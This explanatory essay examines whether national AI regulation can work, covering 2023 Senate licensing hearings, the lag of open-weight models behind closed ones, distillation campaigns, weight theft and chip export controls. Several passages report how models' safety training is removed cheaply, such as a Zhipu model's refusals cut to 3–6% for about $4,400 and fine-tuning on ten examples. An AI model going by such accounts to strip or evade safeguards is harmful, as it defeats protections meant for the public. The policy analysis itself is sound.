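# Can national AI regulation work when models and know-how are already global?

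## The argument that one country's AI rules are futile, and the first replies

According to the futility argument, one country's rules on artificial intelligence cannot work, because AI models, the know-how to build them and the companies that supply the equipment already exist in many countries. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, made this argument to a US Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, while senators were considering whether AI developers should need a government licence. Supporters of licensing, including the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, think a country can usefully act before the rest of the world agrees.

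How much control a government has over an AI model depends a good deal on who holds its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a hosted service, so a government that objects to the model can order the developer to change the service or shut it down. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. After their release, an order to the developer can't recall the copies, because they are on machines the developer has no access to.

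Training and running models also takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The amount needed has grown since 2012, when researchers trained AlexNet, an image-recognition model, on two Nvidia graphics chips (GPUs). OpenAI's later language model GPT-3 ran on thousands (Dally, 2023, *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*). Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, tend to need the most compute.

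Licensing would require government permission to train, release or deploy certain models, so someone would have to decide which ones. As Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the same subcommittee in May 2023 that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of compute, which regulators would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as change a person's beliefs or behaviour, or help create new biological agents.

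### The hearing and the licensing framework

Four days before the September hearing, Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, had announced a framework for AI legislation, a one-page statement of principles (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). The framework, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, they would have to test models before deployment, manage risks and report serious incidents, and the oversight body could audit them.

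The rest of the framework did not depend on licences. People harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible. Developers would disclose information about training data and safety, and consumers could ask for a human to review adverse decisions. Congress would also use export controls and sanctions to limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries. These limits make sense only if the United States has something its adversaries cannot easily get elsewhere, and Dally denied that it does.

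In his opening statement, which his office published as *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI to social media and warned that AI would be even harder to contain once it had spread. He wanted to move quickly and hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but Congress passed none.

The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), records testimony from three witnesses: Dally, Microsoft president Brad Smith, and Boston University law professor Woodrow Hartzog. Senator Jon Ossoff asked them whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell it, or to use it, which the framework had left vague. Smith answered that a company would mostly need it to deploy a model. He compared a new model to a new Boeing aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration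 (FAA) certifies before an airline can fly it. Developers might also have to tell an authority when a large training run begins and ends.

### Dally's argument

Dally put the argument most strongly in writing. He wrote that making AI safe and trustworthy would require countries to agree on common rules, "with the participation of every major power", and that anything less would not be effective. When he spoke, he asked for "multilateral and multi-stakeholder cooperation" and did not mention the major powers. He supported his conclusion with two claims and added a third under questioning.

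The spread premise is that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Researchers publish their algorithms, anyone can send software across the world instantly, and many development tools and foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) are open for anyone to use.

The chokepoint premise concerns what developers need to build the next model. A chokepoint is something that few suppliers provide, so whoever governs those suppliers can impose conditions. Dally wrote that no nation, "and certainly no company", controls one in AI. American computing platforms might be the cheapest to run and the easiest to use, he wrote, but developers abroad had other viable choices. In the hearing he went further and argued, using Singapore as a hypothetical example, that restrictions could backfire. Customers who could not buy American chips would buy chips elsewhere, software engineers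 would write their programs for those chips, and leadership in the technology would move to whichever country made them.

Dally stated the relocation premise in reply to Ossoff, who had asked how any of this could work without international law. Ossoff imagined a model built to help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction. Once trained, he said, such a model is easy to carry around, and somebody could load it onto an offline device. Dally agreed, saying that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive, and that a developer could train them in a data centre anywhere. He thought it would therefore be hard to regulate the creation of models, "because if people can't create them here, they'll create them somewhere else", but that a country could effectively regulate their use and deployment.

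If all of this is right, a government cannot recall the copies that exist, deny chips to new projects or hold on to the people who build models. But the claim about people leaving depends on the claim about chips. A developer who leaves the United States still needs compute, so moving defeats an American rule only if Washington cannot set conditions on chips used abroad.

The premise that models and know-how have already spread also has a gap, because it does not cover models that nobody has trained yet. In his own testimony, Dally defined frontier models as a coming generation that would vastly exceed anything available in 2023, and he distinguished them from systems such as ChatGPT and Llama, which millions of people had already explored. He wrote that the new models might have unexpected abilities that are difficult to detect, and that developers should not release them before they are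 safe. Published algorithms make it easier for others to build such models eventually, but how soon they can do so is an empirical question.

Nvidia sells the chips that export controls cover, so Dally's employer stood to lose sales if senators concluded that a chokepoint existed.

Dally opposed requiring a licence to create a model, whatever its later use, but he supported licensing some uses of AI, so summaries that call him an opponent of all licensing are wrong. Driving, flying, medicine and banking already require licences, he wrote, and AI services in high-risk sectors should require them too. (When he spoke, he said "could be" and "when necessary".) A medical chatbot would have to meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements, and a lender using AI would have to obey lending law. When Ossoff asked where to draw the line, Dally contrasted a model that determines a medical procedure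 with one that controls the temperature of a building. He also endorsed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI and wanted a human being between a model's output and any grievous harm it might cause. He dismissed the fear behind many proposals to license model creation, that a general AI might escape human control, as science fiction.

### The replies in the room

Blumenthal answered with precedents. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashed, he said, airlines around the world looked to the United States for the redesign and the approval. He said international cooperation on atomic energy had also worked in many respects, though it was "not always completely effective". He also compared AI to nuclear proliferation, where the United States cooperates on safety even with adversaries but does what it can to stop American companies from helping the Chinese or Russian nuclear programmes, partly by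 controlling exports of enrichment technology.

Dally immediately objected to the nuclear comparison, saying that AI "really" has no chokepoint. He was right about the analogy. Controls on enrichment equipment restrain other countries because the equipment is hard to replace, and the dispute is over whether advanced chips are equally hard to replace. The aviation comparison holds up better against his objection. Foreign airlines look to American certification because they want to buy and fly the aircraft, so American rules have influence abroad even though they can't stop other countries from building planes. That influence would not help much against someone who copies a file of weights and wants no customers.

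Blumenthal's more practical suggestion was a "know your customer" duty, like the one that obliges banks to check whom they serve. He pointed out that most AI companies rent their computing from cloud providers, so the law could require a provider to make sure that a customer leasing a supercomputer is not the Chinese military. Smith had already proposed the same duty. He told Ossoff that banks had worked under such rules for 30 years and that, although "nothing is perfect", the rules had done a lot of good against terrorist and criminal uses of money. The duty would cover anyone who rents a large amount of compute from a company that obeys American law, but it would not cover Ossoff's offline device.

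Hartzog conceded that point. He said there are limits to what anyone can ever know about who runs a model, and that tracking the entire chain of AI would require unprecedented surveillance. But he thought this settled little, and he wanted lawmakers to stop treating AI as inevitable and to ban some practices outright, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public spaces. When discussing foreign competition, he spoke of leading by example and said the United States should not want to run a race to violate human rights.

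Of the witnesses, Smith disagreed most clearly with Dally. He called licences essential for the most advanced models and for certain high-risk applications, but not enough for everything else. He also thought the United States led the world in chips, through Nvidia, and in cloud infrastructure and foundation models, and he suggested export rules that would tie the three together. A country that worried Washington might receive chips only for a data centre run by a trusted company, with checks on the customers and limits on use. Such a scheme makes little sense unless the US lead, though short of a monopoly, gives Washington some bargaining power.

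Smith then took up the claim that somebody else will sell whatever an American company refuses to sell. "I get it", he said, but he argued that a company or a country needs to be clear about how it wants its technology used. If Microsoft turned down sales to prevent abuse, "that's the best reason in the world to lose some business". This is a moral reply that does not dispute Dally's facts. Smith would still think it wrong to make the sale even if another seller did so and the abuse went ahead, so his answer is incomplete for a legislator who wants to know whether the abuse will stop.

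Smith also described the hardest case for a licensing regime. An academic with modest amounts of data and few chips might build an open model that does four things well instead of ten thousand, and one of the four might be helping to design a virus. A licence requirement written for a handful of giant models would not cover it, while one broad enough to do so might burden so many researchers that only large companies could comply. Smith called this a hard problem and described Microsoft's efforts to build safeguards into the data centres where open models run, but he offered no other solution.

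Hawley co-wrote the framework, including its export controls, and spent much of the hearing on Microsoft's ties to China: its research centre in Beijing, its roughly 10,000 employees in the country and a database of 10 million faces that, Hawley said, China had used to train facial recognition. He told Smith that Microsoft should decouple from China. Smith replied that Chinese facial recognition was homegrown. Hawley's questions suggest that he thought American technology and training contributed to China's abilities, but he never raised the matter with Dally. He said he had "nothing further" when Blumenthal offered him the last word, shortly after the exchange about chokepoints.

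### Marcus on whether it is too late

Marcus, who was not at the September hearing, had testified to the subcommittee alongside Altman on 16 May 2023. His proposals went further than Smith's. According to the Senate transcript, he wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, modelled on the FDA's review of medicines. To get a licence, a developer would have to argue, in a safety case open to qualified outside reviewers, that the product's benefits outweigh its harms. A "nimble monitoring agency" would track products after release and could recall them. He thought the United States probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI, and he had also argued for an international agency in an invited essay for *The Economist*.

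Senator Dick Durbin raised the futility argument four months before Dally did. He said Congress might create a great agency with power over American companies, but it would have nothing to do with what arrives from outside the country. Marcus largely conceded the point, answering that an international body could work properly only if it took in "the whole world" and that the diplomacy was above his pay grade. He added that companies might support such a body because none wants to train 190 versions of an expensive model for 190 sets of national rules.

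Marcus and Dally hardly differ on the need for global rules, but they disagree about what a country should do in the meantime. Altman, who agreed with Marcus, said that the United States should act first and could draw in other countries because of the chip supply chain, the limited number of competitive GPUs and US power over the companies. Dally's premise about chokepoints directly contradicts Altman's argument.

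When Senator Cory Booker remarked that nobody could put this genie back in the bottle globally, Marcus replied, as Hendrix recorded, "There are more genies yet to come from more bottles". His example was machines that can improve themselves, which he thought did not yet exist. Even if it is too late to control AI that has already been released, rules can still apply to later systems.

He also separated research from mass deployment. Marcus had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but told senators that he did not think a pause was realistic and had signed to draw attention to the problem. Blumenthal, the Senate's leading advocate of licences, also opposed a pause. He made the futility argument himself, saying "The world won't wait". Marcus's answer was to let research continue, so that the country keeps pace with its rivals, and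 to control the scale of deployment. A company might release a product to a million people, or ten million, and find the faults before it reached a hundred million.

That answer works well where one company runs the service and can count its users, but poorly for open-weight models, which can reach a hundred million people through thousands of separate operators, none of them large. The promise of catching the next model before it spreads also depends on the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one. If the lag is short, review before release gains little time.

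### The unstated premise, and what "work" means

If everything Dally said about spread, chokepoints and relocation is true, no single country can guarantee that nobody, anywhere, will build a given model. But concluding that one country's rules are ineffective requires a fourth premise, which Dally never stated: that a rule achieves nothing unless it stops something everywhere.

Few people would accept the fourth premise when it is stated this plainly, and it is hard to reconcile with Dally's own support for licensing high-risk services. A hospital in Ohio has to use an approved system whether or not China approves the same one. Blumenthal ("not always completely effective") and Smith ("nothing is perfect") both rejected the premise in passing. Much of the disagreement in the room came from people using "effective" to mean different things, and it helps to distinguish at least five meanings.

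| What a rule might "work" at | It succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Preventing everywhere | nobody in any country builds or uses the capability |
| Delaying | the capability arrives, or spreads, later than it otherwise would |
| Reducing harm at home | fewer people in the regulating country suffer the harm |
| Holding firms to account | a court or regulator can penalise an identifiable company for what it did |
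| Shaping rules abroad | foreign governments or companies adopt similar rules |

Dally's premises are strongest as an argument against trying to prevent harm worldwide, and they hardly weaken the case for accountability. In May, Hawley had asked why Congress should not simply let people sue AI companies for the harm they cause. Such lawsuits require a defendant within reach of an American court, but not Beijing's agreement. Hartzog's proposed ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces would likewise protect people in the United States whatever other governments allowed.

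Harm at home is a mixed case, because some of it comes from abroad. Smith said that after the 2023 fire on Maui, people who regularly spread Russian propaganda discouraged residents from going to the agencies that could help them, while what Microsoft believed was a Chinese-directed campaign blamed the fire on an American weather weapon. An American licence would not bind the people behind either effort. It could keep them off American services, and a "know your customer" duty would help, but they could use an open-weight model instead.

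The fourth premise is closest to true for harms that a single failure can cause. Ossoff's weapons model and Smith's four-skill virus model could cause such harms, since one misused copy might be enough and a pathogen released in another country would cross the border. A national rule that delayed such a model by a year would still have failed at prevention. The value of that year would depend on what governments did with it, for instance whether they had better defences against the disease by the time somebody else built the model.

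## How fast models and know-how spread

Dally's premise that models have already spread is true of every open-weight model released so far. For future models, it matters how long a new ability takes to get from the company that first builds it to anyone who wants it, and whether a government can lengthen that delay. Estimates of the delay range from about two to ten months.

### The routes out of a laboratory

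A government can't undo the publication of research, but companies decide what to publish. Dally said that researchers publish their algorithms, which was already a poor description of frontier AI research when he said it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, left out the model's size, training data and hardware.

Releasing weights is just as final. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, says the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model, ban a user, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. Until the release, though, one company holds the weights. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI began selling access to its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). For those 12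 days the model was closed, and a government with authority over Moonshot could have demanded tests or stopped the release, but the US government had no such authority.

Theft can spread models and know-how without the developer's consent. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. That June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how it had happened. Trade secrets can be stolen too. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres. A conviction may deter other engineers, but it doesn't recover what was taken. Governments can do more by requiring better security in advance. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et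 al., 2024) catalogues 38 ways to steal weights and sets out five levels of protection against increasingly skilled attackers.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to give it some of the other's abilities. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen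 laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has reasons to attribute their progress to copying. But US security agencies came to a similar view. In a joint September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named six Chinese developers and judged that distillation was the core of their strategy. The agencies also judged that it shortened development and cut costs, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

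The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. But if the agencies are broadly right, some of the spread depends on continued access to American services, which a government can act on. The "know your customer" duty that Blumenthal and Smith proposed for cloud providers could also cover companies that sell access to models. It would probably slow the copying rather than end it, since Anthropic already refused to sell Claude in China and the accounts gained access anyway.

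### How researchers measure the lag

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag between closed and open-weight models by taking an open-weight model's score on the day its weights come out and finding when a publicly available closed model first scored as well. The scores come from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses the same scale over time. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had released a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

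Open-weight models' lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one, and then it drops. A figure measured just after a release therefore understates how far behind open models usually are. Among earlier flagship models, Raschka found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Other researchers use different tests to estimate how far behind open models are. The research group Epoch AI has its own general index and made a separate estimate for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives a looser bound.

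| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | general index | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | general index, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
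| International AI Safety Report 2026 | general | under a year |

The gap between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative. Developers can train on published questions, by accident or to raise their scores, which makes a model look better than it is. If developers of open models do this more than developers of closed models, the short estimates understate how far open models lag.

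The lag behind closed models also depends on the kind of task. On AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI treated this as weaker evidence, because it has few such simulations and because a model that stalls might lack hacking skill or might be poor at long tasks. In AISI's earlier tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

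Careful measurements can disagree even about past lags. Raschka's 71-day lag for Llama 3.1 405B starts from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But the research firm SemiAnalysis, which scores each period's models on tests suited to that period, found that open models caught up with GPT-4o only in December 2024, with DeepSeek V3, a lag of about seven months.

Forecasts of the gap have done no better. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword used a plot of the same gap to forecast a frontier-level open model on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Nathan Lambert thought the long-run gap would depend more on economics than on ability, because revenue pays for the next round of investment.

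All these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the time between the first model with an ability and the first open model to match it may be months longer than the measured lag. A government could use that extra time only if it knew about the private model. Smith suggests that developers tell an authority when large training runs begin and end, which would help.

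### What a lead of a few months is worth

One can convert a lag in months into the length of task a model can do. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. If open models are L months behind, they can do tasks 2^(−L/3.6) times as long as frontier models can. The best public models reached 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so open models would manage about 8.5 hours (0.31 times as long) with a six-month lag and about 15 hours (0.56 times as long) with a three-month lag.

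This assumes that the lag on general tests also holds on METR's tasks, most of which involve software. AISI's result on the simulated network suggests the lag could be longer for long tasks. If the lag stays constant in months, the ratio stays constant too, but the difference in hours doubles every 3.6 months.

The cost of using AI at a given level of ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Open models are often cheaper. AISI paid roughly $85 for a long run on its simulated networks with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $46 for the open model GLM-5.2. Lower running costs let someone who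 already has a capable model run it many more times, but they do not enable that person to train a frontier model.

Training a model to a fixed standard also gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results. More people can afford to train a model as good as last year's (the access effect), and whoever spends the most can train a better model than anyone has had before (the performance effect). Old abilities therefore spread while the largest developers keep reaching new ones first. A rule that binds only those few developers can cover most dangerous abilities when they first appear, but it cannot stop them from spreading later. Smith's academic with a small model for designing viruses may be an exception, because a specialised model can need much less compute.

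Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, coined the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous AI ability's first appearance and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argued that governments should expect such abilities to spread and use this time to prepare. For a model that could help design a pathogen, preparing might mean screening orders for synthetic DNA.

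The clearest test so far came in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it to selected organisations to secure their software. In July AISI could not say whether open models would soon make a similar advance. By September, about five months after the restricted release, an American developer had reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

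In June, Uren (2026) concluded in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the spread of Mythos's abilities could no longer be stopped. He was roughly right about how soon others would have them. The restriction was still useful, because defenders with Mythos had months to repair flaws before anyone could download an equivalent. But they had to be quick. Epoch AI found in October that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Attackers also don't need the best model. The House committees cited public reports that whoever breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn had used a tool running on a DeepSeek model.

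### The case against restricting open weights

Zuckerberg argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that keeping American models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could carry one off on a thumb drive, much as Dally had told Ossoff. Closing them would mainly hurt universities and small companies that could not build their own. He also expected open models to be safer, because more people could examine them and because governments and large institutions, with more compute, could hold off criminals who had the same models. That last argument is more persuasive for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, than for pathogens, where an attacker may need to succeed only once. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models, so it loses less by giving them away than OpenAI or Anthropic would.

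Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer, can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A law that required such a guarantee would amount to a ban on release, leaving the full power of the technology to the few companies and governments that held the weights. He preferred to regulate how models are used. His worry about concentrated power does not depend on the argument that restrictions are futile, and it would be more serious if they worked.

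In July 2026, 32 companies and organisations signed a joint statement defending open weights. They included Nvidia and Meta, as well as OpenAI, whose most capable models are closed.

Supporters of restriction answer that a company can still release a model after holding it back for six months, but cannot recall one it released too early. The safeguards it trained into the model may not last either. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House committees reported that people could cut the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. Companies also still decide whether to release each new model. Zuckerberg himself wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to make open.

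But an American law can make only some companies wait. On Raschka's figures, the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American one, so a ban on American releases at today's level would leave the better model available. A ban on releasing the weights of frontier models would achieve more, because no equivalent is available to download. It would protect a lead of a few months if developers could also prevent theft and distillation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise concludes that developers lose control once they publish weights and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

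### American policy and Chinese models

The US government first examined at length whether to restrict open-weight models in July 2024, in a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The NTIA assessed marginal risk, meaning the danger an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools, such as a search engine. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and advised the government to monitor the models, collect evidence and act if the risks grew.

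By the same test, an American release that only matches the best Chinese model adds little risk, but publishing the weights of a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have added a lot.

President Trump revoked the executive order behind the NTIA report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged open-weight models. Congress has since focused on competing with China. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a September bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In October the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that Chinese laboratories had become the global default, and therefore called for a legal safe harbour for open weights.

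The House committees, both under Republican chairmen, documented that default in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's account. Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It could replace most of them almost immediately, but one might take six months to replace.

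Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contracts with them, so spending figures are a poor measure of how far the models have spread. The chairmen compared the models to the Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment that Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. They thought models would be harder to trace because companies can adapt and rename them.

None of the committees' 12 recommendations would get the weights back. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, have the government evaluate the models, create an "AI bill of materials" so buyers know which models a product contains, and fund an American alternative. These are mostly rules about use, which Dally thought a country could enforce. The Business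 Software Alliance, a trade group, was wary of wider limits and asked lawmakers in December to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

American companies also depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish. The committees noted that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If Beijing restricted access, companies could keep the copies they have, but the lag would grow until someone else released something better. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model was already about six months behind.

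## Whether any country controls something AI developers need

Dally told the senators that no nation controls a chokepoint in AI. He was wrong in practice about the most advanced chips, because the United States and a few partners control the supply and China has not yet replaced it. But some chips get past their controls, Chinese companies have trained good models despite them, and restricting chips does not remove already public model weights from circulation.

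### Nuclear technology and encryption

Blumenthal compared AI to nuclear technology, where the ideas spread but the hardware mostly didn't. The physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but a bomb also needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are expensive, hard to hide and full of parts that few companies sell. Supplier countries have coordinated their export rules since the 1970s. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though these include North Korea and Pakistan, which built bombs despite these rules, Pakistan with centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands.

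Opponents of AI controls often prefer to compare AI with encryption. In the early 1990s American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, because the rules did not restrict printed books.

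US companies could generally export encryption only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are 2^40 possible 40-bit keys, about 1.1 trillion, and in 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying them on his institute's computers. Americans could use 128-bit keys, of which there are 2^88 times as many. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy encryption from suppliers outside the US.

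The rules also faced a challenge under the US Constitution. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge agreed with him that source code is speech and that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it in advance, as did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government relaxed the rules to let companies export strong encryption after a review and let anyone publish source code after notifying the government. *The crypto wars are back*, a blog post by the security company Corgea, draws the lesson for AI that such controls mainly restrain the people who least need it.

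Anyone can easily copy model weights, just as they can encryption software. But one programmer with a personal computer wrote the encryption program PGP in 1991, whereas training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips. AI is therefore closer to the nuclear case before training and closer to encryption once somebody publishes the weights. The nuclear comparison also makes chip controls look more effective than they are in one respect, because every new bomb needs more uranium, while a single training run produces a file that can serve any number of users.

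Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, similarly proposes governing hardware rather than restricting the circulation of model files. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, he argues that such restrictions push users towards unsupervised channels and leave poorer countries dependent on foreign cloud companies. He would govern the hardware eventually through an international body that does for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology.

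### Why chips are easier to control than software

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues make the standard case for governing compute, arguing that it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and that its supply chain is extremely concentrated.

Compute is detectable because a frontier training run needs large buildings full of chips and enough electricity for a town, and these show up in satellite images, power contracts and sales records. It is excludable because a seller can refuse to deliver chips and a cloud provider can close an account, whereas nobody can withhold an algorithm that has been published. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count a buyer's chips and multiply by their speed to work out the largest training run the buyer could manage, while talent and ideas have no comparable measure.

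The concentration is easiest to see stage by stage.

| Stage | Leading companies |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) |
| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung (South Korea) well behind |
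| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) |

No country has all of these, so Dally was right in the narrowest sense. But the American foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods, including the chips TSMC makes in Taiwan, if their makers used American technology or equipment. To restrict ASML's most advanced machines, the United States relies on the Dutch government, which has never let the company ship one to China.

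Some researchers want to go further and build the controls into the chips. Gomes describes a proposal called FlexHEG, which would put a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. The processor could, for example, certify that a training run stayed below a set amount of compute without revealing anything else about the model. A chip could also carry an operating licence that works offline but needs periodic renewal, and it would slow down or stop if the licence lapsed. That would make smuggled chips much less useful. Gomes concedes that older chips would keep running for years without these safeguards and that the plan needs Nvidia and TSMC to cooperate. Chinese chips would presumably lack the device unless Beijing agreed to it.

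A cap on compute also weakens as algorithms improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the compute of today's leader could match today's model in two years. The leader benefits from better algorithms too, so the cap can preserve its lead without preventing others from eventually reaching a particular ability.

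Compute controls are weakest against people who only want to run a model. As Gomes points out, free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed open-weight models on ordinary computers. Changing a model can also be cheap. In an experiment he cites, Qi and colleagues broke down a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. Chip controls do limit how many copies of a large model someone can run at once, which matters for a state planning a large hacking campaign but hardly at all for one person who needs a few answers about a virus.

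### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The first rule restricted chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with full computing speed but slower connections. A year later the government extended the restrictions to the H800. By then Chinese companies had bought many of them, and DeepSeek used 2,048 to train its V3 model, published in December 2024.

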